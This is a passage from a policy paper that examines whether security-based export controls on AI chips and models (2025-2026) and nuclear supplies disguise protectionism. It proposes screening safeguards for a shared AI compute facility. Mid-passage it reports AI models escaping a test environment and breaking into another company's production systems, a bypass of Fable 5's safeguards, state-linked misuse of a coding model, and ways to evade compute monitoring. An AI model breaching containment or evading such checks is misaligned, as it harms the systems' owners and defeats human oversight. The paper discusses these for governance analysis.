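The last two kinds of evidence therefore seem to have decided the outcome, though the Appellate Body said that doubts about Australia's internal controls carried little weight. A weak scientific case could not have been decisive, since Europe had one too. Europe's ban looks more like overcaution by a government under pressure from frightened consumers.

Equal rules are not a complete defence, however. If American farmers relied more on hormones, a universal ban would still cost them more, though the Appellate Body did not treat that difference as proof of disguise. A supplier regime could similarly apply one condition to members and outsiders, knowing that only newcomers would struggle to meet it.

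### Why security claims are harder to test

The consistency test needs a comparable case. Security officials can nearly always say that a refused buyer is unique, because its intentions, neighbours and history of smuggling all affect the danger. The salmon panel's approach would help, because two cases need to share only one relevant risk to be comparable. The government would then have to explain any differences between the buyers, but those differences would not prevent the comparison.

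Testing whether a milder measure would be enough requires a stated level of acceptable risk. Export control lists set precise thresholds, such as the missile regime's limits on range and payload, but these describe the product, not the chance of misuse that a government will accept. When Washington offered India a smaller Cray under a security plan, it did not say how much risk of a weapons calculation it would tolerate, so nobody could show that the same plan would have made the larger machine safe enough.

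All the tests need evidence. Canada could quote Australia's draft and final reports and its consultants' advice because Australia had published them or released them for discussion. Export licensing files are usually secret, and a refused buyer often knows only that it was refused. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also keep their denial notices confidential, and Article XXI lets a government withhold information.

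Sometimes public facts allow a comparison anyway. The American sanctions over India's rocket engine punished the Russian seller but would have spared a French one that had its government's permission. The buyer and the engine were the same, so the risk in India would have been the same too. Washington could have answered that France belonged to the missile regime and would police the sale. Under the opening clause of Article XX, it would have had to show that this difference justified the unequal treatment. Article XXI has no such clause, so a panel could use the comparison only to judge whether the security claim was plausible and made in good faith.

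## AI access denials in 2025 and 2026

No WTO panel has examined the American controls on AI chips, because China's complaint about them has stalled. But the United States rewrote its AI export rules several times between January 2025 and November 2026, and China proposed its own rules in October 2026. These rules allow comparisons between buyers and products that pose much the same risk, like the comparison with bait and aquarium fish in the salmon case.

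### The three-tier framework

On 15 January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that 18 close allies could buy advanced AI chips on preferential terms, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none. Every other country had a cap on the computing power it could import. Some American allies in this middle tier protested.

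The framework also put model weights under export control for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations, which is 100 times the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt.

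In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that the Commerce Department complained of burdens on American industry and damage to diplomatic relations. The department did not discuss the weapons or cyberattacks that the framework was supposed to prevent.

### Chips for a share of the revenue

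In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell H200-class chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

The payment does not make a chip safer. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia would earn a profit of 40 on an order and that the chips would eventually force the United States to spend 60 more on defence. If the government takes 25, Nvidia still gains 15 and makes the sale, but the country ends up 20 worse off. If the government charged 60, the full amount of the harm, Nvidia would turn the order down. The sale benefits the country only if the harm is below 40, and officials who believe it is ought to explain why they refused such sales before.

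Selling to a rival is not protectionism, because the buyer gets what it wants. Nvidia might add the government's share to the price, which would make Chinese AI companies pay more than their American competitors for the same chips. But before the sales were allowed, Chinese companies could not legally buy those chips at all.

### Does an undefined danger let commerce in?

Gupta and Reddie trace both the framework's withdrawal and the H200 sales to a flaw in how the rules were written. Officials said they feared that AI would help people make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer networks, but they wrote rules about chip speed and the number of training operations. They never defined the uses they wanted to prevent, so a government that wanted to relax a rule did not have to show that those uses had become less likely, and the debate could shift to lost sales and industrial competitiveness.

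Gupta and Reddie also consider computing power a poor guide to danger. The Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Chinese companies have trained leading models on chips that complied with the export controls. Gupta and Reddie would instead define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated ability, and have evaluators independent of the companies test continuously for dangerous abilities. Officials would use the results to set the thresholds for chips.

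The best reply is that a clear definition would not have stopped a government that wanted to sell. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition for reactor sales was very clear, yet its members made an exception for India when the market and the alliance looked valuable enough. A danger can also be real without a list of forbidden uses. Officials designed the October 2022 chip controls to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces, and fast chips help an army with many tasks that nobody could name in advance. The Ukrainian example shows that limits on computing power miss some weapons, not that they miss all of them. Gupta and Reddie themselves accept that computing power matters.

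The argument is more persuasive as a point about evidence. Australia never assessed how much risk the alternatives to its salmon ban would leave, so nobody could prove that a milder rule was enough. American officials likewise never said how much risk from an H200 they would accept, so outsiders cannot tell whether banning the chip or allowing it was the mistake.

Testing what a model can do also has a disadvantage, because it requires more judgement than counting operations and so leaves more room for favouritism. In June 2026 the US government acted on a demonstration of a model's abilities, and its developer disputed what the demonstration proved.

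### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model and released two versions on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who would use it to defend software.

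On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 1 pm on 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic kept them running, and at 5:21 pm it received the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

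The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, when Anthropic restored it worldwide, a day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

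In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and stops risky requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

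The letter stretched the law, because the Commerce Department had long advised that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, was not an export. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued over the letter, while Anthropic negotiated.

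### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter named foreign military intelligence services as the danger. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave more detail on X, saying that a trusted partner of both sides had found a serious flaw in Fable's safeguards and that the government had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the flaw. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with it, and Tech Policy Press cautioned that the account rested on a single source.

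Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed no capabilities that other models lacked. It later reported that several less capable models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had produced the same results. Because Anthropic was testing a claim made against it, its results need outside confirmation. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, provided some when she told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the change.

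### Hazard, politics or trade

Fear of a real hazard explains the sequence of events fairly well. Officials first asked for a fix or a withdrawal, and they lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the technique. The models' abilities were also unusual. Anthropic had reported that an earlier preview found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

Restricting only foreigners makes less sense, since an American criminal could exploit a flaw as easily as a foreign spy. But officials had first demanded that Anthropic take the models down for everyone, and they then used export control law, which does not cover Americans at home. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, blames such improvised measures on the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law. With one, the government could have ordered a pause for all users and published its reasons.

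The case for a political motive rests on an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" and the administration then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order and said it showed he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, stresses that the government reviewed the model before its launch, then forced it offline within a day of a corporate complaint. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

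The government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI gave it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government would have had no reason to slow OpenAI if it only wanted to punish Anthropic. But officials made their request to OpenAI before its launch, while they gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline after its own. The quarrel may explain this harsher treatment, even if it did not cause the intervention.

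Mercantilism, the use of trade rules to enrich one's own country, is the weakest explanation. The order cut an American exporter off from its foreign customers and, according to another CEPA commentary, pushed buyers towards cheaper suppliers, including Chinese ones. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejects the idea that Washington was aiming at Europe and says the order reflected either a legitimate concern or a disproportionate response. Selected American organisations did regain Mythos 5 first, on 26 June, but Fable 5 returned five days later for users both in the United States and abroad.

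Amazon's part is hard to read as an attack on a competitor, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Nobody has publicly named the other callers, and Axios reported only that they called. If one of them sold a competing model and had asked for the shutdown, its call would be the kind of evidence that critics of the Glavkosmos sanctions lacked.

### China's draft controls

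A columnist in the Indian newspaper Business Standard thinks most of the recent trade restrictions imposed in the name of security were disguised mercantilism. He hesitates to say the same of AI restrictions because China, which had used cheap models to extend its economic influence, was considering limits on its own best models. He takes this as a sign that the security worries might be genuine.

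On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments for a month. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would restrict exports of the weights and source code of models that were trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. The ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems.

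Foreigners could still use the restricted models online. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes access through application programming interfaces, which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. Technology already in the public domain would remain unrestricted, and exporters of open-source AI could get automatic licences.

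One part of the new rules took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes an interim system under which companies must register any export of the listed technologies in advance, which no earlier revision of the catalogue had required. By 22 October, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

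The draft therefore supports the columnist's argument less than the earlier reports did. Under it, China would keep tighter records and reserve a power to refuse, but its companies could still sell online access and publish many of their models.

### The American rule of November 2026

In November the United States formally repealed the three-tier framework, including its control on model weights. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad because they cannot import the chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said it wanted to stop this way of getting around existing restrictions.

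Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an arms embargo. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. About 760 H200 chips would reach it.

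Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement does not apply if the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States, although the exporter must report the transaction. A supplier therefore needs a licence to send chips to a Malaysian company's data centre near Kuala Lumpur, but not to send the same chips to an American company's data centre next door.

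BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

### The "safety cartel" charge

Some people suspect AI companies, as well as governments, of using safety for commercial ends. They believe the leading American laboratories form a "safety cartel" that exaggerates the dangers of AI to bring about rules that would shut out cheaper open-weight models. Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering about AI to pursue regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to a company's own advantage.

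The suspicion has a sensible economic basis. Chinese open-weight models are often cheaper than American closed ones, and customers can run them on their own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a leaked 2023 Google memo warning that the leading laboratories had "no moat" to stop others from catching up. They add that the laboratories need continual investment for training and that announcements about dangerous models help attract attention.

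Safety rules could give these companies the advantage they lack. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, block requests and ban customers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it without being monitored. If a law required every developer to monitor its users, closed laboratories would already comply, but open-weight developers could not. Eastern coal interests gained similarly from the Clean Air Act's scrubber requirement, which burdened their cleaner western competitors.

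Testing requirements would also burden small companies more. A mandatory test costing $10 million would take 0.1% of the annual revenue of a company that earned $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earned $100 million.

The danger the laboratories cite is real. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment, found an unknown vulnerability and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for isolating the test poorly and choosing to reduce the safeguards, and they reject the popular claim that the models went rogue. They also cite a similar admission by Meta in August. OpenAI is unlikely to have announced the break-in to look responsible, because the incident reflects badly on the company.

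These incidents support rules about how laboratories contain their own models, but they provide little evidence on whether governments should restrict open-weight ones, since OpenAI's models were closed. The best evidence on open-weight models comes from government testers, who have no product to sell. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the comparison does not show what an ordinary customer could do with them.

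Closed models can be misused even when their developers monitor them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it linked to the Chinese state using its coding system to attack about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on its own servers, but by then the group had broken into a few of the targets.

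The laboratories have also asked for rules that would bind them. On 10 June, two days before the directive, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of models for cyber, biological and other risks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. After the directive suspended access to its models, Anthropic repeated in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. At the end of June it asked that such rules apply equally to all frontier developers.

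A testing law might cost the laboratories less than it costs their smaller competitors, so a laboratory's support for one is only weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's position did work against it in June, though, when the government used the kind of power Anthropic had said the government should have, but without the safeguards the company had asked for. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating the severity of flaws in safeguards. Newcomers might have to meet this standard, so the established companies' role in writing it deserves scrutiny, although Anthropic has invited other developers to join.

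There is little basis for calling the laboratories a cartel. They compete for customers, and nobody has shown that they agree on prices or limit what they sell. They also could not keep prices high while Chinese developers publish strong models for free. The more serious possibility is that they will persuade governments to shut out open-weight competitors, but so far the restrictions have mostly fallen on closed models. The three-tier framework controlled only closed weights, the June directive applied to a closed laboratory, and the November rule ended the control on weights altogether.

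### Applying the five indicators

| Indicator | American chip rules | Fable and Mythos directive | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the controls cover | Fast chips, whatever their use | Two models that officials considered uniquely capable | Very large or highly ranked models, alongside solar and biomedical technology |
| Whom the government refuses | Military rivals, but also some friendly countries | Every foreigner | Foreign customers who want their own copy of a covered model |
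| Whether the government restricts its own side | American-owned buyers escape the November licences | An American company lost its customers | Chinese developers need permission to license abroad |
| When the rules loosen | After complaints from industry, or for a share of revenue | After Anthropic blocked the reported technique | Automatic licences for open-source AI |
| What the government offers instead | Computing power from American-owned data centres | At first nothing, then access for selected partners | Online access through Chinese providers |

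The directive comes closest to a safety measure on these indicators, although a clumsy one. The severe cost to an American company and the removal of the controls after a technical fix are both evidence against protectionism.

China's draft is more mixed. A model's usage rank measures its popularity rather than its danger, so a top-ten criterion would cover ten models even if all of them were harmless. The draft would also restrict technology for making solar modules, which has no obvious connection to cyberattacks or human control of AI. These choices suggest that Beijing also wants to protect industries in which China leads. Online access keeps foreign customers dependent on Chinese servers but also lets the provider detect misuse, so it is consistent with both security and protectionist aims, as was the offer of reactor fuel in place of enrichment technology.

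The American exemption in the November rule is the clearest sign of commercial protection in these cases. A trustworthy Malaysian operator would face delays that its American competitor avoids, and could lose customers at home while it waited. An official could argue that American companies are easier to investigate and punish, much as Washington might have defended its gentler treatment of French rocket sales. But Washington could reduce the same risk by exempting any operator, of any nationality, that admits inspectors, reports its customers and can account for its chips. The rule already does something similar for the United Arab Emirates, where transactions involving only preapproved entities need no new licence.

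## Safeguards for screening AI workloads

A shared AI compute facility would also have an incentive to favour some companies over others, because some members' companies would gain if it rejected certain applicants. Following a single job from application to result shows where those companies could influence the outcome and what might stop them.

Suppose a university in a small member state wants to train a model that proposes new drugs for leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that sandflies spread. The run needs 5 × 10^22 operations, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval and monitoring for runs of that size. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 64 chips would finish in about nine days.

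Reviewers would have good reason to look closely, because a drug model has to recognise poisonous molecules to discard them, and someone who reversed that instruction could use it to search for poisons. But a company in one of the founding states already sells access to a similar model, and it would rather sell to the university than compete with it.

### Writing the rules

A committee has to write the hazard rules before anyone applies. It might forbid models that can design chemical weapons, or models that design new molecules. The broader rule sounds more careful, but it would also keep every newcomer out of an established company's market. That company's chemists would probably advise the committee, since they know the subject, and they could sincerely support the broader rule.

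Published criteria should therefore name the harm, explain how the forbidden kind of job contributes to it, and state how much risk the members accept. Gupta and Reddie found that the American chip rules did not name the harm, and the lack of a stated risk level undermined Canada's argument for a milder salmon rule. The university could offer to remove the dangerous ability from its model if the rule were about chemical weapons, but no offer would satisfy a rule against designing molecules.

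Published criteria also help people who want to evade them. A user could split a run of 5 × 10^22 operations into six smaller ones, each below the approval threshold of 10^22. The facility can counter this by adding up each customer's use over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to count chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without inspecting the customer's data or code. Customers can also spread their work over several providers, so the count would have to cover all of them.

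The facility could publish its rules but keep its test questions and detection methods secret. Secret rules would harm honest applicants more than evaders, because a determined evader can submit trial jobs and see which ones pass.

### Where the threshold falls

The university needs approval only because its run exceeds 10^22 operations, and any such limit goes out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better training methods to reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. They want an expert panel to revise the limits regularly, using tests that show when a model has matched earlier performance with less computing power.

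If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a panel that wanted to hold constant the ability of models that can be trained without approval would have to cut the 10^22 limit to 1.25 × 10^21 after three years. Laboratories that had worked freely would then need approval, while a company that had trained its model before the cut would still have it. The cut would therefore strengthen incumbents even if the panel had done its job properly.

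Testing finished models as well as new runs would reduce this advantage. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether developers may release risky models. If the same test applied to models already on sale, the company's product would have to pass it too. However, hospitals and researchers could lose a product they rely on if it failed.

### Classifying the job

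Before training, the university plans to simulate how molecules move (molecular dynamics). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that measurements of power use alone cannot distinguish these simulations from AI training. No published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that also measures network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to hide what they were doing.

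Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose the facility runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of which are misdeclared, and the software misclassifies 5% of both the misdeclared and the correctly declared jobs. It would catch 19 of the 20 misdeclared jobs but also flag 49 of the 980 correctly declared ones, so 72% of its 68 alarms would be false.

Favouritism could enter when staff decide how to respond to alarms. They might phone a familiar company and resolve an alarm within an hour, but suspend an unknown university's job for a month. An alarm should therefore start an inquiry and never justify a refusal by itself, and the inquiry should follow the same steps for every customer. If each inquiry took half a day, 68 alarms would take one engineer 34 working days.

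### Choosing the reviewers

The university's application now goes to people who understand both toxic chemistry and large models. Few people do, and many of them work for companies that sell such models. Belfield suggests using independent outside assessors, but those who hope for contracts with these companies would be less independent.

Recusal means that a reviewer with a stake in the outcome steps aside. The rule should cover employment, consulting fees, shares and patents, both current and from the past few years. Suppose 40 people in the world can judge the university's model and 28 have a stake in a competing product. The remaining 12 are enough for a panel of three. If 38 had a stake, the remaining two would be too few. The facility could then let conflicted experts answer factual questions in writing, with their interests on record, while reviewers from neighbouring fields voted.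 Those reviewers would know less and might therefore be more cautious.

Recusal does not remove national loyalty, so no state whose companies sell a competing product should supply a majority of the panel.

The facility could also hide the applicant's name from the panel. Somebody must still check who the applicant is, so the facility would have to split the file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes identity checks that cover a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. One office would do these checks and pass the technical file to the panel under a number.

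Hiding applicants' names would often fail to keep them anonymous in a small field. Perhaps three groups in the world have a large collection of compounds tested against the leishmaniasis parasite, and any expert could guess which one had applied. Hiding the name also hides useful facts, such as whether the laboratory has ever lost dangerous material. It works best for routine jobs, where thousands of applicants look alike and a clerk might otherwise favour a famous name.

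### Deciding, and deciding in time

Belfield proposes that developers submit a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. He thinks the burden would be small because only a few giant companies carry out the largest runs. It would not be small for the university, whose run needs about 13,900 chip-hours, or roughly $35,000 at $2.50 an hour. Paying two researchers to spend three months on a safety case could easily cost more than that. The facility could provide standard forms and staff to help fill them in, as long as those staff took no part in the decision.

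If the panel has doubts, it should have to offer a narrower or monitored run before it may refuse. It could ask the university to leave out data on the most poisonous families of compounds, or approve the full run on condition that the finished model stays on the facility's servers, where staff can log requests to it. This requirement follows the "less restrictive alternative" principle in trade law, as did the security plans for exported supercomputers.

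Monitored runs can also shut out competitors. A university that can never take its model out of the facility cannot license it to a drug manufacturer. The monitors would also see the university's methods, so they should have no ties to competing companies. The facility should impose these restrictions only if it would impose them on an incumbent's equally capable model.

If the panel still refuses, it should explain in writing which rule the job breaks, which feature of the job breaks it, what alternatives the panel considered and why each was not safe enough. The university should get the full text, while a public version leaves out details that would help a poisoner. Writing the reasons takes perhaps a day for each refusal, but auditors can use them to compare decisions across applicants. Applicants should also be able to appeal to people who took no part in the decision.

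Delay can do as much damage as a refusal, and officials need not give reasons for it. In American export licensing, referring applications to other departments has been one source of delay. In 1989 the Commerce Department took an average of 8 working days to process applications it handled alone and 67 to process those it referred, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). Some of the referred cases were more sensitive, so consultation does not explain the whole difference.

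A deadline needs a rule for what happens when officials miss it. The National Academies describe one under which Commerce went ahead with its preliminary decision unless another department took the case to a higher level within ten days, so departments with doubts had to raise them in their own names.

Approving every late application would be dangerous. Suppose one application in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers miss the deadline in 5% of cases. If the delays were random, one dangerous job would get through for every 20,000 applications. But dangerous jobs are harder to review, and if reviewers were late on half of them, one would get through for every 2,000 applications. A better default would let the university begin the narrower, monitored version of its run while a named official took a few more days to decide on the rest. The facility would still need enough reviewers to make delays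 rare.

### Keeping the queue separate

Even a safe job may have to wait for free machines. If the same people judged hazards and allocated computing time, they could reject an unwelcome applicant and cite whichever reason was harder to check. The hazard panel should therefore decide without knowing how full the facility is. A different office should then allocate time by a published formula, such as a fixed share for each member state and a lottery among that state's applicants.

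This requires a second office to handle allocation, and it moves some of the problem there. That office could leave the university at the back of the queue for two years without ever calling its model dangerous, so it should have to publish how long each approved job waited.

### A reserve for refused buyers

If the panel wrongly refuses the university, the university will lose months even if it wins its appeal. Nuclear trade already has a reserve for buyers whose supply has failed. The IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan that holds low-enriched uranium, the raw material for power-reactor fuel.

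The uranium bank took 13 years to set up. In 2006 NTI promised $50 million on condition that others gave $100 million. The Arms Control Association reports that Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and the European Union supplied the rest. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010. Kazakhstan was the only country that formally offered to host it, according to NucNet. The bank began operating on 10 December 2019 with 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan runs the site.

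The IAEA sets five conditions for a state that wants to buy:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium to one of its nuclear power plants.
- It cannot obtain the uranium on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest report on the state concluded that it had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's board is not considering any problem with inspections there.
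- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and inspections under it will cover the uranium from the bank.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the board informed. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and needs the agency's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.

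These conditions leave little room for commercial favouritism. None of them depends on who built the reactor, whether the buyer competes with a supplier or how it votes at the United Nations. Most concern facts already on record. The board approved them before anyone knew which state would apply, so no member could shape them to exclude a particular applicant. The official who applies them did not write them. A shared computing facility could check the university's identity in the same way, by asking whether it has complied with earlier conditions, secured its data and admitted inspectors.

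Politics could still affect the result. A state loses its eligibility as soon as the board takes up a problem with its inspections, even if the board has found no breach, and the main fuel suppliers sit on the board. The director general would also have to decide whether a supplier's refusal on safety grounds counted as an "exceptional" disruption. India, whose Tarapur station lost its American fuel supply, would fail the fifth condition because it keeps some facilities closed to inspectors.

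The bank also depends on other countries' cooperation. The uranium leaves the site by train, and the IAEA needed an agreement with Russia to move it through Russian territory. A buyer must then find a plant that will turn the uranium into fuel, so a supplier that controlled the plant could still block the buyer. A computing reserve would have the same weakness if it offered chips without the software and engineers needed to use them.

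Nobody has tested any of this. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that no state had asked for the uranium since the bank opened. That may be because the commercial market worked well or because the bank discouraged suppliers from cutting anyone off, and the lack of requests doesn't show which.

Users refused access to a computing facility would need such a reserve more than nuclear buyers do, because they would have fewer alternatives. Besides the bank, the IAEA lists a Russian reserve, a British guarantee for enrichment services and an American stockpile. The bank also leaves states free to build their own enrichment plants, whereas a global limit on computing would remove the equivalent option. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, but only one to three companies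 at many steps in the AI supply chain.

The reserve could be small. If a facility with 10,000 chips set aside 200, they could complete the university's run in about three days, or some 126 runs of that size in a year. At $2.50 per chip per hour, a year on those chips would be worth about $4.4 million. Because computing time, unlike uranium, cannot be stored, the facility should lend the reserved chips to users who accept that it may interrupt their work. A buyer from the fuel bank pays for the replacement, which makes sense when nobody is at fault, but after a wrongful refusal the facility should pay.

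### When a hazard rule should expire

A screening rule may outlive its purpose. If anyone can download a model that designs poisons as well as the university's would, refusing the university no longer makes anyone safer, but it still protects the company. American export law has had a procedure for this situation, the foreign-availability review, since the late 1970s, but its record is discouraging.

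An exporter can ask the Commerce Department to lift a control if foreign buyers can get the item elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* sets out four tests. The foreign item must be of comparable quality, actually be available to the country in question, come from a source outside American jurisdiction, and exist in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. For a military rival, that means enough to meet its armed forces' needs. An item that another regime member exports under licence does not normally count as available. The exporter must provide evidence, such as product names, production figures and estimates of demand.

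If the commerce secretary finds that the item is available from foreign suppliers, he must lift the national-security control, according to the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations. The president can override him. In the 1980s a president who did so had to negotiate with the foreign suppliers to end that availability, and if he had not succeeded after 18 months at most, the licence requirement ended.

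GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) found that the department had begun 35 of these assessments by July 1987 and finished nine. Only two of the nine led it to lift a control because of foreign availability, one on saws for cutting silicon wafers and the other on a type of infrared detector. In three others it decided that the existing rules had never required a licence, and in four it kept the control.

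The standard time for a decision was 90 days, but the nine took 16 months on average. One unfinished case had been open for 47 months. Foreign companies would not readily reveal their production figures, and the office had few analysts. GAO also blamed Commerce's reluctance to overrule the Defense Department, which Commerce denied.

Defense often disputed drafts that found an item available, but it had never opposed one that found an item unavailable. Although the law required Commerce only to consult Defense, Commerce published two findings of unavailability within a month of receiving Defense's comments, while one draft that found an item available had been waiting for more than three years. Overcaution could explain the whole pattern, so every official involved may have been sincere. Companies told GAO that they would make little use of the procedure unless it led to the removal of controls.

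Allies could also delay the lifting of controls. Commerce published its finding on the wafer saws in July 1986 and lifted controls on exports to non-communist countries within a week. Getting CoCom's consent for sales to the Soviet bloc took another eight months, two of which the American government spent clearing cables internally.

The procedure achieved more under pressure. By January 1988 Commerce had also lifted or eased controls on some propellers, precision grinding machines and a chemical. The House and Senate had each passed a bill that would end the licence requirement if Commerce did not decide within 180 days (House) or 120 days (Senate). The Defense Department objected that strategic goods might be exported without proper analysis.

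In 1996 the government exempted controls on certain encryption products from the foreign-availability provisions, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The reason given was that courts and the public could not examine the facts without exposing classified information. The commerce secretary could still consider foreign availability if he chose. Encryption software is easy to copy and send abroad, so the exemption removed the test for controls that were especially likely to fail it.

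A more recent case went better. In July 2014 a trade association told Commerce that China was already making its own plasma etching tools, which cut fine patterns into chips. Officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a factory that used one of its machines. In February 2015, within five months of opening the assessment, they agreed with the association, according to the Federal Register (2015). They could not remove the tools from the Wassenaar Arrangement's list on their own, so they proposed the change through the State Department. In May they made the tools eligible for an existing licence exception.

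A shared facility should reverse the burden of proof. Each hazard rule would lapse after, say, two years unless the members renewed it on evidence that it still prevented harm. The university would not have to prove that a dangerous model was available elsewhere, and delay would no longer favour the incumbent. The American tests would be quite easy to apply to models, because downloading a model is enough to show that it is available and copies are plentiful.

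Expiry has risks. If renewal needed unanimity, one member could end a rule that the others thought vital, so a large majority should be enough. Members might also let a good rule lapse through neglect. And if a single leaked copy counted as wide availability, one theft could end a rule. The test should be whether the people the rule is meant to stop can already get the ability, including the equipment and skill to use it. When members need more time, they could take one extension with published reasons, modelled on the 18 months in American law.

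### Equal rules for the strongest members

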